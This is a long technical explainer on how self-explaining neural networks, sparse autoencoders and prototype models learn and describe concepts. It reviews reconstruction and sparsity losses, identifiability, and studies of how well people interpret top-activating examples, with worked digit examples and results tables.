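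| Image | Concepts of A | Sparsity penalty of A | Concepts of B | Sparsity penalty of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar only | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Both strokes | (1, 1) | 2 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Loop only | (0, 1) | 1 | (−1, 1) | 2 |
| Total | | 4 | | 4 |

Both encoders have a reconstruction loss of zero and the same sparsity penalty. If the correct score is 2 for a bar plus 1 for a loop, the coefficients (2, 1) with A and (2, 3) with B both give that score for every image, so the two models make identical predictions. The gradient penalty is zero for both models because their coefficients never change.

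But the explanations differ. For the image with both strokes, A attributes 2 points to the bar and 1 to the loop. B attributes nothing to its first concept and all 3 points to its second. That second concept is active exactly when an image contains a loop, so a user would probably name it "loop" and wrongly conclude that the bar made no difference. Erasing the bar would lower the score from 3 to 1.

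B would have the lower loss if images with both strokes became more common than images with only a loop, and A would if they were less common. How often each combination appears in the training data determines which concepts the user gets.

This holds beyond the example. When concepts are mixed, the coefficients can change to compensate, as they did earlier for "stroke plus loop", and so can the decoder and the gradient penalty's conversion from concepts to pixels. Sparsity is the only term in the 2018 loss that favours one mixture over another.

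### What the two terms leave out

Squared error weights all pixels equally, whether or not they help identify the class. Suppose a thicker pen changes 60 pixels of a digit, while the gap at the top that separates a 4 from a 9 changes only 6. A concept for thickness then reduces reconstruction error about ten times as much as a concept for the gap, although thickness doesn't help identify the digit. The prediction loss pushes the encoder to represent the gap as well, but it doesn't remove the concept for thickness. This probably helps explain why the 2018 CIFAR-10 model learned mostly dominant colours, since a blue background fills much of a photograph.

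*Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited* objects that users then have to filter out irrelevant concepts by subjective judgement. It describes fidelity as the relevance of the concepts, which is stricter than the original wording. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola require that the concepts preserve relevant information, so an encoder that also preserves irrelevant information would meet their requirement.

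Sparsity limits how many concepts are active, but it doesn't limit what each one contains. An encoder with ten concepts could reserve one for each digit, so that only one is active per image. That is as sparse as possible, but each concept would mix every stroke, angle and proportion typical of its digit. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks: A Review* gives the example of a single concept that represents both thickness and roundness. Concepts could also overlap, since one for upright 7s and another for slanted 7s would share most of their strokes and never be active together.

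Finally, neither formula uses human input such as words, labels or judgements, so if people recognise a learned concept, this is because of the data and the architecture.

### DiSENN: concepts that should vary independently

*Self-Explaining Neural Networks: A Review*, a student paper, found few explanations that made sense in its own reproduction. It proposed a redesign, DiSENN, to address mixed concepts directly. DiSENN keeps the coefficient network but replaces the concept encoder with a β-variational autoencoder. This is meant to disentangle the concepts, so that each follows one factor of variation in the images, such as width or slant.

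A variational autoencoder encodes an image as a range of plausible values for each concept, with a mean $\mu_i$ and a spread $\sigma_i$. During training, the decoder receives a random draw from that range. Neighbouring concept values therefore have to produce similar images, which an ordinary autoencoder doesn't require. A second term pulls every range towards a standard bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1:

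$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \beta \sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_i^2\right)$$

A concept with mean 0 and spread 1 for every image adds no penalty and carries no information. A precise value such as $\mu_i = 2$ with $\sigma_i = 0.1$ adds a penalty of 3.8 times $\beta$. Carrying information therefore increases the penalty, and a larger $\beta$ increases it further. The standard bell curves are independent of each other, so the team hoped that the concepts would become independent too.

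The team described a concept by changing its value step by step and using the decoder to produce an image at each step. In one example, the first concept controlled the width of a digit and the second its angle. In the explanation of a 7, the images for the second concept changed from a round blob to a 7, as the blob split on the left, and then to a diagonal stroke. This concept counted in favour of "7" and against "5", as one would expect. But concepts 1 and 2 still overlapped, and the team concluded that better explanations would require progress in disentanglement.

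There is a mathematical reason to expect such trouble. Suppose that width $w$ and angle $a$ are independent and each follows the standard bell curve. Then the mixtures

$$\frac{w + a}{\sqrt{2}} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{w - a}{\sqrt{2}}$$

are also independent, and each follows the same curve. A decoder that first undoes the mixing draws exactly the same collection of images. The images alone therefore can't reveal whether the real factors are width and angle or the two mixtures.

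*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) proves that learning disentangled factors from unlabelled data is impossible without built-in assumptions about both the model and the data. It adds that real data may have structure that well-chosen assumptions can exploit. DiSENN could therefore succeed on some datasets, but making its concepts independent is not enough to make them match the factors people would name.

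### VaeSENN: separating style from class

*Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited* concentrates on irrelevant information. Its model, VaeSENN, uses two β-variational autoencoders, one after the other:

1. The style encoder reads the image, and its decoder receives the correct class label along with the style code. The label already says that the digit is a 4, so the style code only has to record how this particular 4 looks.
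2. The concept encoder reads the same image, and its decoder receives the style code along with the concepts. The concepts then only have to record what the style code leaves out.

Only the concepts go into the weighted sum. Neither step prevents duplication, so a concept may still record slant, but doing so uses up information capacity and no longer improves the reconstruction.

On MNIST, the style encoder largely worked as intended. With the label fixed at 4, changing either of two style values rotated the digit, and changing a third moved its horizontal line up or down. Accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 was comparable to that of the original design. Plots of 4,000 concept lists from test images showed a smoother arrangement than with the original design, and the decoder's drawings stayed more recognisable when noise was added to the concepts. There was no clear gain in diversity.

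The smoothness is unsurprising, because a variational autoencoder is trained for it. Separating style from class has a more serious drawback. If the style code contains everything except the class, the decoder can reconstruct the image even when the concepts contain only the class. In the extreme case, the explanation of a 7 would be that the image has the concept "7". A person might mention the position of a horizontal line when explaining why a digit is a 4, but that detail ended up in the style code, which the prediction doesn't use.

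*Exploring Siamese Networks for Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, a follow-up by Günther, Höhn and Schnuck, goes further in this direction by dropping the reconstruction loss and training the concept encoder on three images at a time. The encoder learns to give similar concepts to two images of the same class and dissimilar ones to an image of another class, which again strongly encourages concepts that restate the class. The goal was concepts that change little when the image changes slightly. On MNIST, the model reached 99.03% accuracy, compared with 98.89% for an original self-explaining network trained with the same gradient penalty.

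### C-SENN: contrast instead of reconstruction

The original design is harder to apply to street scenes than to digits. A decoder that reconstructs a whole photograph needs many parameters, and the gradient penalty requires the derivative of every concept with respect to every pixel. Sawada and Namamura (2022), in *C-SENN*, report that the original design could not run on their driving data.

They started from M-SENN, a modified version of SENN from *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts* (2022), an earlier paper by the same two researchers. M-SENN calculates the gradient penalty with respect to an object detector's features instead of the pixels. It also replaces the decoder with a discriminator, a small network that takes a list of concepts and the features of an image and predicts whether they belong to the same image. The concepts must therefore contain information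 specific to their image, but they need not contain enough to reconstruct it. In street scenes, the concepts were still hard to interpret.

C-SENN replaces the discriminator with two contrastive losses, which compare concept lists with each other. The first pulls together the concepts of images that call for the same driving action and pushes the others apart. The second, called Barlow Twins, uses altered copies of the images. An object detector finds cars, signs and other objects, and white noise covers everything outside the detected areas. If $R_{jk}$ measures how closely concept $j$ on the original images agrees with concept $k$ on the altered copies, the loss is

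$$\sum_j (1 - R_{jj})^2 + \lambda \sum_{j \neq k} R_{jk}^2$$

The first sum is small when each concept keeps its value after noise hides the background, which favors concepts that represent objects. The second is small when different concepts are unrelated, so it encourages diversity more directly than limiting the number of active concepts does.

Sawada and Namamura tested the model on BDD-OIA, a set of driving scenes with 16,802 training, 2,270 validation and 4,572 test images. The task is to say which of four actions are possible. People had also labelled each image with 21 concepts, such as "green light". C-SENN learned 21 concepts of its own without using these labels. The comparison included a concept bottleneck model, which learns to predict the human labels first and then derives the action from them. The scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of correct alarms with the share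 of cases found, and higher is better:

| Model | Forward | Stop | Right | Left | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network without concepts | 0.540 | 0.666 | 0.110 | 0.151 | 0.367 |
| M-SENN | 0.705 | 0.727 | 0.339 | 0.385 | 0.539 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.795 | 0.732 | 0.431 | 0.483 | 0.610 |
| C-SENN | 0.772 | 0.744 | 0.486 | 0.469 | 0.618 |

C-SENN improves substantially on M-SENN, with gains on all four actions. It leads the concept bottleneck model by only 0.008, doing better on two actions and worse on the other two. Still, matching that model is a good result, since it had human concept labels and C-SENN did not.

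There is less evidence that the learned concepts are meaningful. The 21 concepts had little correlation with each other or with the 21 human labels. Sawada and Namamura examined heat maps and found concepts that responded to traffic signals, to the right side of each object and to the foot of each object. They suggest that the right sides help with right turns and that such concepts could offer new insights. They may be right, but the names are their own interpretations of the maps, and nobody tested whether other people would choose the same names. Many concepts also covered several objects at once. The highlighted areas became larger with 10 concepts instead of 21, so the concepts depend on a number that the designer picks in advance.

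The contrastive losses don't prevent mixing either. The first depends only on dot products between whole concept lists, which stay the same if the network rotates the concepts into mixtures, as in the example of width and angle. The second can also stay at its minimum after such a rotation if the concepts are equally strong and unrelated, because two concepts can be unrelated even when each is a mixture.

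### Sparse autoencoders: the same two terms inside trained models

Researchers who study large language models now use reconstruction and sparsity on a much larger scale. A sparse autoencoder takes the activations of a trained network, the numbers that one of its layers produces for an input, and rebuilds them from a sparse list of units. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, write the loss as

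$$\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

where $a$ is the list of activations and $\lVert h \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the units. This is the concept loss from above with activations in place of pixels. A common variant, Top-K, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ strongest units for each input.

Three things differ from the concept encoder of 2018:

| | Concept encoder of 2018 | Sparse autoencoder |
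|---|---|---|
| Rebuilds | The input image | Activations of a trained network |
| Number of units | Far fewer than pixels | Usually more than activations |
| Training | Together with the classifier | After the network, which stays fixed |

The first difference reduces the problem of irrelevant information, because a trained network has already discarded some of what its task doesn't need. The second reflects a widespread hypothesis that networks overlay features to store more of them than they have neurons. A dictionary with many units could separate these features. The third makes a sparse autoencoder a post-hoc tool, since the network's predictions don't pass through the autoencoder's units.

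But training can still produce different concepts each time. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In one case, with 131,000 units on a layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across runs. Autoencoders with the penalty on absolute values were more consistent than the Top-K kind. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes consistency a formal requirement, calling an autoencoder identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data are guaranteed to give approximately the same units, apart from their order and sign.

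*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) finds that the features that recur in every run carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The other features matter little individually and mostly respond to rare surface forms of words, but as a group they occupy the same small regions of activation space in every run. They divide up those regions differently from run to run, much as encoders A and B cover the same two strokes with different concepts.

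### How well the units match human concepts

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a single unit corresponds to a concept that people already have. The concepts were the first letters of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. First letters are convenient because it is clear which tokens start with a given letter. The test covered 168,964 tokens and 36 sparse autoencoders for the language model Gemma-2-2B, for a total of 936 autoencoder-letter pairs.

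For each pair, they took the units that were active on at least 70% of the letter's tokens and picked the one active on the fewest tokens overall. They counted a match if at least 70% of the tokens that activated this unit started with the letter. Even with these lenient thresholds, only 5% of the pairs matched. The rate was 9% for the Top-K autoencoders and 2% for the others.

The share was again 5% when Zhang and colleagues instead chose the unit with the best F1 score for the letter, so the method of choosing the unit doesn't explain the low figure. The language model did represent first letters, since a simple linear classifier with access to the labels identified them from the same activations with 95.8% accuracy. However, the 936 pairs are not independent, because they all involve one layer of one model and the same 26 letters. Spelling may also be an unusually awkward kind of concept.

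In 55% of the pairs, the unit covered the letter and no other letter but was too broad, typically activating on 2.7 times as many tokens as the letter has. For example, the unit for "b" also responded to "getBean" and "listBox". Zhang and colleagues describe such units as detecting roughly "the letter near the start", but no simple description fits them well. Four simple rules, such as "starts with the letter" and "contains the letter", and a fifth that a language model wrote all reached F1 scores of only 0.55 to 0.65 in predicting which tokens activate the unit.

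One of their cases also shows sparsity hiding a concept. In one autoencoder, the unit for "s" missed 682 test tokens that start with "s", including "stasis". On 306 of them, a unit for the letter sequence "st" carried the information about the first letter instead. That unit also responds to "estanding", and only 56% of the tokens that activate it start with "s". A user who saw the "s" unit at zero for "stasis" would wrongly conclude that the word doesn't start with "s", just as a user of encoder B would overlook the bar.

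Combining units sometimes helps. Zhang and colleagues looked for the set of units whose joint activity best identified each of ten classes of photographs. The best combinations reached an F1 score of 0.90 for Top-K and 0.75 for the other kind, while a linear classifier trained with labels reached 0.998 on its training data. The comparison gives the classifier an advantage, but the gap is still large. Combinations are also harder to interpret than a single concept.

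### Building a concept layer from sparse features

Several groups have used sparse features as the concepts in a new classifier. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP, a model that places images and texts in a shared space. It names each unit after the text closest to it in that space, then trains a linear classifier on the units. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) has language models propose names and score them, then discards concepts with low scores, such as those that describe the background.

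De Santis and colleagues do not use the units directly, because they regard a unit's name as only a hypothesis about what it does. Their model, M-CBM, treats the units as suggestions:

1. They train a sparse autoencoder on the activations of an ordinary image classifier and remove units that are rarely active.
2. GPT-4.1 receives ten images that strongly activate a unit and ten that don't, and proposes a name. Units with nearly identical names become one concept.
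3. GPT-4.1 marks the concept as present or absent in up to 1,000 images.
4. A new concept layer learns to predict these marks from the classifier's activations, and a sparse linear classifier predicts the class from the concepts.

M-CBM uses a language model in its second and third steps to give the concepts human meaning, which the 2018 concept loss did not provide. Its final weights are the same for every image, so it has no coefficient network, and its only black box is the part that computes the concepts.

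To keep explanations short, De Santis and colleagues count how many concepts it takes to cover 95% of the total size of the contributions. The table gives accuracy when this number averages five. The datasets are CUB (200 bird species), ISIC2018 (seven kinds of skin lesion) and ImageNet (1,000 classes of photographs):

| | CUB | ISIC2018 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
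| M-CBM | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| VLG-CBM | 69.1% | 64.6% | Too expensive |
| LF-CBM | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |
| *Discover-then-Name* | 48.1% | 43.9% | 60.2% |

VLG-CBM and LF-CBM take their concepts from a language model that was not given the classifier's features. (The VLG-CBM figures are for a variant that doesn't restrict concepts to particular classes.) *Discover-then-Name* has to use CLIP instead of the original classifier, which partly explains its low scores. M-CBM scored three to seven percentage points lower than the original classifier, a modest loss for explanations with about five named concepts. It has many concepts in total, 278 for the birds and 2,648 for ImageNet, and naming and marking each one cost about 16 cents.

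The names can still be wrong. For skin lesions, M-CBM learned some concepts about skin tone, and De Santis and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 over-interpreted the highlighting they had added to the example images. Good accuracy doesn't rule out such errors. When they replaced the bird concepts with random words and repeated the procedure, accuracy was lower with three to five concepts per explanation. With ten or more, the random words did about as well as the real names, because the concept layer passed on information about the species that was unrelated to the concepts' names.

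## Describing a concept by training examples

Neither reconstruction nor sparsity gives a concept a name. M-CBM gets its names from a language model. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola leave the naming to the user, who looks at each concept's top-activating examples. For concept $i$ and a training set $X$, these are

$$X^i = \underset{\hat{X} \subseteq X,\ |\hat{X}| = l}{\operatorname{argmax}} \ \sum_{x \in \hat{X}} h_i(x)$$

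To describe concept $i$, a program computes its activation $h_i$ for every training example and keeps the $l$ examples with the highest values, where $l$ is a small number that the designer chooses. This selection doesn't use the coefficients, so the examples can show what the encoder responds to but not how the model uses the concept.

### Two readings of the same three digits

Suppose a training set contains eight digits and $l$ is three. The invented activations below are for two encoders, one that responds to slanted strokes and one that responds to 7s.

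| Image | Slant encoder | "7" encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Slanted 7, long stem | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Slanted 7 with crossbar | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Slanted 7, thick pen | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Slanted 1 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Slanted 4 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Upright 7 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Upright 7 with crossbar | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Round 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A user sees the same three images in both cases, and "slanted stroke" and "is a 7" both fit them. But the two readings lead to different expectations about other digits. If the concept has a coefficient of 2 for some class, a slanted 1 gets a contribution of 1.6 with the slant encoder and 0.3 with the 7 encoder.

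A reader can answer the question only by looking at images further down the list, especially the slanted 1 and the upright 7. Here a fourth image would be enough, but MNIST has thousands of 7s, so the top hundred images could all be slanted 7s. This may be why concept C3 of the 2018 model has two published descriptions, a diagonal stroke and a stroke with a dash.

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, note that checking a description against the most activating images measures only its recall, the share of those images that it fits. They recommend measuring the correlation, over all images, between a unit's activation and the presence of what the description names. For the slant encoder in the table, "slanted stroke" and "is a 7" both fit three out of three images, but the correlation is 0.98 for "slanted stroke" and 0.11 for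 "is a 7".

The drawback is that people have to label far more images. The researchers estimate that labelling a whole dataset for one unit and one description costs about 600 dollars with three raters per image. They reduced the cost of their full comparison from 108,000 dollars to 720, mainly by showing raters the images that affect the correlation most. The crowd workers also gave the wrong label 13% of the time. If 50 of 50,000 images contain a lizard, a single rater with that error rate would correctly identify about 44 of them but also report lizards in roughly 6,500 other images.

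### What the top of the range leaves out

A concept contributes to predictions at all its values, not just the highest. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a unit's influence comes from its top images. They set each unit of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, to zero, one at a time, and recorded the change in accuracy and loss on each of 50,000 photographs:

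| Most activating images | Share of the unit's total influence |
|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.26% |
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 77.5% |

The top 15 images each have almost nine times the influence of an average image, but they are so few that they account for very little of the total. Images with lower activations can also look quite different. One unit responded to snow and skiing at high values and to dog-like animals at lower ones, so a user couldn't tell from a grid of ski slopes why the unit was moderately active for a dog. A concept that is zero for most inputs should be easier to describe by its top images, because fewer images share its influence. The 2018 sparsity penalty encourages such concepts but doesn't guarantee them.

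The student review *Self-Explaining Neural Networks* adds that showing the examples with the highest values is arbitrary, since one could just as well show those with the lowest. The algebra supports this if the encoder can output negative numbers. Replacing $h_i$ with $-h_i$ and $\theta_i$ with $-\theta_i$ doesn't change any contribution, the gradient penalty or the sum of absolute values. The decoder can also flip the sign of its weights on $h_i$ to keep the reconstruction the same. The two models then behave identically and have the same loss, but the second displays the examples that had the lowest values in the first. For the slant encoder, the user would now see a round 0 and two upright 7s, and would probably struggle to name the concept. Which version training produces depends on the random starting weights.

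### Synthesized inputs and learned filters

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola mention two other ways to describe a concept but leave both for future work. One is to construct an artificial input that activates a single concept and no others, by searching for the $x$ that maximises

$$h_i(x) - \sum_{j \neq i} h_j(x)$$

The subtraction gives artificial images an advantage over training examples. If every slanted 7 in the data also activates a concept for the top bar, the training examples will always show both features together, but an artificial image could contain only the slant.

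An unrestricted search tends to produce images that people can't interpret, however, so engineers add terms that favour natural-looking results. Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) object in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* that the images then reflect those terms as well as the network. For example, an image could look like a pen stroke because the added terms favour smooth lines.

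The other proposal is to look at the filters the encoder has learned. A filter in the first layer is a small pattern of pixel weights, and one can often see that it detects an edge at a certain angle. But in the 2018 MNIST model, there is no single picture to look at for a concept, because each concept combines the outputs of all the filters in the second convolutional layer, and those filters operate on the outputs of the first layer rather than on pixels.

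### Can people predict a unit's response?

If top-activating examples explain a unit, people who have seen them should be able to tell which new images will activate it. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this on GoogLeNet, an image classifier. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly.

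Ten participants chose correctly 92% of the time with natural photographs as examples, compared with 82% with synthesized images and 50% for guessing. This is the best evidence for the 2018 paper's choice of real training examples over artificial ones. The number and kind of examples also matter. In a second experiment with 23 people, accuracy was 91% with the full set of natural images but only 73% with a single strongly activating one. Three participants said the least activating images were important to their decisions, but the 2018 display shows several of the most activating images and none of the least.

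The 92% is close to an upper bound, because the new photographs also came from the two extremes of the unit's range. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the test with more than 1,900 people and 767 units from nine models. Accuracy with natural examples was about 80%, and newer and larger models did no better than GoogLeNet. Accuracy fell sharply when the new photographs were less extreme. In the digit example, it is easy to tell a slanted 7 from a round 0 under either reading, but hard to classify the slanted 1.

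People can recognise that an image will activate a unit without knowing which part of the image matters. An earlier study, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021), tested whether they could identify that part. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square patch covering a different place, and had to pick the copy that activated the unit more. Without any examples, they were right 60% of the time, perhaps because they guessed that covering the main object would matter most. Examples of any kind, natural or synthesized, raised this only to 66–68%. A grid of slanted 7s probably has the same weakness, since every image contains both a stem and a bar, and nothing in the grid shows which one the concept depends on.

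### The apparent meaning depends on the dataset

The selection rule searches one dataset, and another dataset can suggest a different meaning for the same concept. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most activated individual units of BERT, a language model. For unit 221, the top questions from the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages described historical events and began with a date. Those from novels described characters taking an object, such as a business card, out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. Each list alone would have suggested a clear meaning. On average, the units had 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets.

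Two annotators examined each list of ten sentences. Some lists came from the top of a unit, some from the top of a random direction (an arbitrary weighted mixture of all 768 units), and some were just random sentences:

| Source of the ten sentences | Both saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of a single unit | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top of a random direction | 82% | 18% | 0% |
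| Random sentences | 14% | 38% | 48% |

The random directions looked as meaningful as the units, so a clear theme among the top examples is weak evidence that training has found a natural concept. The encoder in the previous section that computed "bar minus loop" would also have a grid with a clear theme. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect partly to BERT, which tends to place similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest in any direction are often alike. The annotators also contributed to the effect. At least one of them saw a pattern in more than half of the random lists, and one annotator reported 1.6 patterns per list while another reported 0.56.

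These results come from 87 lists and a language model whose units had no sparsity penalty, so the figures may not carry over to image concepts, though the practical lesson probably does. If a hospital uses a model on scans from a different machine, the top examples from the original training set may no longer describe what activates the concept there, so someone should run the search again on the new scans.

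### Pointing and naming instead of choosing

The newest of these experiments casts doubt on the two-choice test. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the test but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the unit's ranking, which carry almost no information about it. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. The least activating images were still shown, so participants could work out what the unit did not respond to and choose by elimination.

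In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues reported scores of 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Relative to the new baselines, however, ViT-B/32 ranks higher, at about 26 points above baseline compared with 23 for ResNet-50.

Colin and colleagues therefore dropped the two choices. Their participants saw nine top-activating photographs with heat maps of where the feature was active, plus one synthesized image. Some then clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. Others described it in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on six vision transformers, and the analysis covers 377 people and about 13,400 responses. In the table, 50 is chance for pointing, and agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were:

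| Model | Pointing | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on labelled images | 86 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S, trained on labelled images | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

People can learn something from top-activating examples, since pointing scores were well above chance for every model. But users were most confident with DINOv2, which had the worst pointing scores and the least agreement. A user's confidence that they understand a grid of examples is therefore weak evidence that their interpretation is right.

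Features that were active in a small area were easier to understand. Across the six models, this property had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the pointing score, although six models is a very small sample. The finding suggests that the 2018 CIFAR-10 concepts may be hard to understand, because many of them were dominant colours spread over the whole photograph. The 2018 display also had no heat maps for its top examples, so its users had less information than these participants.

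### Prototypes that take part in the prediction

In a self-explaining network, the top-activating examples are captions. One could delete all of them and every prediction would stay the same. The prototype network by Li and colleagues makes the examples part of the calculation. Its encoder $e$ compresses a digit image into 40 numbers, and training also places 15 prototypes $p_1, \dots, p_{15}$ in the same 40-dimensional space. Each concept is the squared distance to one prototype:

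$$h_j(x) = \lVert e(x) - p_j \rVert^2$$

The model scores each class with a weighted sum of the image's distances to the prototypes, using the same weights for every input. A decoder turns each prototype into a picture, so the user can see what the model compares the image with.

The 2018 paper lists distances to prototypes among its possible concepts, but its rule of selecting the examples that activate a concept most would not suit them. A distance is largest for the images least like the prototype, so the rule would select those images.

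A decoder can draw a recognisable digit only from points similar to those it has met in training. Li and colleagues therefore add two terms to the loss:

$$R_1 = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \min_i \lVert p_j - e(x_i) \rVert^2, \qquad R_2 = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_j \lVert e(x_i) - p_j \rVert^2$$

$R_1$ pulls each of the $m$ prototypes towards some training example, and $R_2$ pulls each of the $n$ training examples towards some prototype. Suppose the encoder returned a single number, and its values for three examples were 1, 2 and 9. Prototypes at 1 and 2 would make $R_1$ zero, but $R_2$ would be 16.3 because no prototype is near 9. Moving the prototypes to 1.5 and 9 would make $R_1$ 0.125 and $R_2$ 0.167. When Li and colleagues removed $R_1$ in an experiment on pictures of cars, the prototypes stopped looking like real images. When they removed $R_2$, some prototypes became near-duplicates.

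The MNIST model classified 99.22% of test images correctly, almost the same as an ordinary network of similar design (99.23%). Most of its prototypes were sharp digits, including three kinds of 6 that differ in the loop and the angle. Again, though, the viewer has to interpret the pictures. One prototype looks like a 2, but its weights are −2.69 for "2", −4.82 for "7" and −4.14 for "8". Since the concept is the distance from the prototype, a negative weight lowers the score of images far from it. Being close to this "2" therefore favours 7 and 8 more than 2. Li and colleagues suggest a plausible interpretation, that the shape resembles a 7 without its tail and an 8 with two ends joined.

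The picture also doesn't show which images are close together in the encoder's 40-dimensional space. Two images can look alike to a person but be far apart in that space, so an attacker may be able to change the explanation with small edits to the image.

Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues (2022), in *ProtoVAE*, develop the idea with a variational autoencoder and several prototypes per class. They write that the 2018 design is only "approximating transparency", because it uses training data to interpret concepts that it can't show directly. In ProtoVAE, a concept measures similarity instead of distance:

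$$h_j(x) = \log \frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \epsilon}$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the prototype and $\epsilon$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the similarity is 4.6 at the prototype, 0.68 at a distance of 1 and 0.10 at a distance of 3. The highest value now has a definite meaning, because only the prototype reaches it. The user also knows what lower values mean, because the similarity falls steadily with distance in every direction.

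The decoded prototypes are blurry, especially for CIFAR-10. Gautam and colleagues regard the blur as a sign that each prototype represents the average of a group, such as 4s with an extended bar or white dogs on a dark background. A real training photograph is sharper but contains accidental details that a user may mistake for the concept.

ProtoPNet, an earlier design, keeps the pictures sharp by regularly moving each prototype to the nearest patch of a training image, so the user sees a real example that the model uses. In Gautam and colleagues' tests, this restriction reduced accuracy. ProtoPNet classified 67.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 83.9% for an ordinary network with the same encoder and 84.6% for ProtoVAE. On a set of sketches, its ten prototypes for "lion" also came from only two training images.

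### Drawing the whole range of a concept

A decoder can also describe a concept that has no prototype, as DiSENN does with rows of pictures. According to *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, each row starts from one encoded image. The chosen concept's value changes in equal steps across a range around its original value, while all the other concepts stay fixed. The width of the range depends on the spread that the encoder gives that concept for that image.

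Such a row of pictures could show whether the concept is "slanted stroke" or "is a 7". If the concept is slant, lowering its value should straighten the slanted 1. If it is "7", raising its value should add a bar at the top of the 1. If the range is wide enough, the row includes medium and low values, and reversing the concept's sign only reverses the order of the pictures.

The 2018 image models also have a decoder from training, so in principle one could draw the same kind of row for them. But an ordinary autoencoder learns to decode only the combinations of values that real images produce, so the values in between may decode to meaningless pictures. Li and colleagues needed $R_1$ for much the same reason. A variational autoencoder is also trained to decode nearby values, and Gautam and colleagues used theirs to turn one prototype of a 2 gradually into another, and a 2 into a 7.

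The pictures depend on the starting image, since changing a concept's value may tilt a 1 but do something else to an 8. They also show how the decoder renders a value, while the prediction uses the value the encoder computes from an image. One can check whether the two match by encoding each picture again and comparing the new value of concept $i$ with the one that produced the picture. The pictures don't show the concept's effect on the prediction, because the coefficients change along with the image. Measuring that effect requires running every picture through the whole network and comparing the contributions.

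## Accuracy and tests that delete a concept

An explanation is of little use if the model predicts badly, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola first checked whether their networks were as accurate as ordinary ones. They then deleted concepts and recorded how the prediction changed, to test whether the coefficients reflect what the output depends on.

### The 2018 results and attempts to repeat them

In 2020, four students at the University of Amsterdam rebuilt the model from scratch, partly because the public code seemed to contain a major bug. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, the page that hosts their code, gives accuracies close to the originals:

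| | 2018 paper | Amsterdam | Logistic regression (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no gradient penalty | 99.11% | | |
| MNIST, strongest penalty | 98.7% | | |
| MNIST, reported result | 99.03% | 98.9% | |
| COMPAS | 82.02% | 80.9% | 78.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.56% | | |

On MNIST's 10,000 test images, the strongest penalty raised the number of errors from 89 to 130. Without the penalty, the network did slightly better than a typical LeNet, the classic digit classifier that it resembles. But small networks do so well on MNIST that there is almost no room for improvement. One reviewer for the NeurIPS conference, which published its reviews with the 2018 paper, therefore asked for more complex datasets, saying it was unclear whether the approach would generalise.

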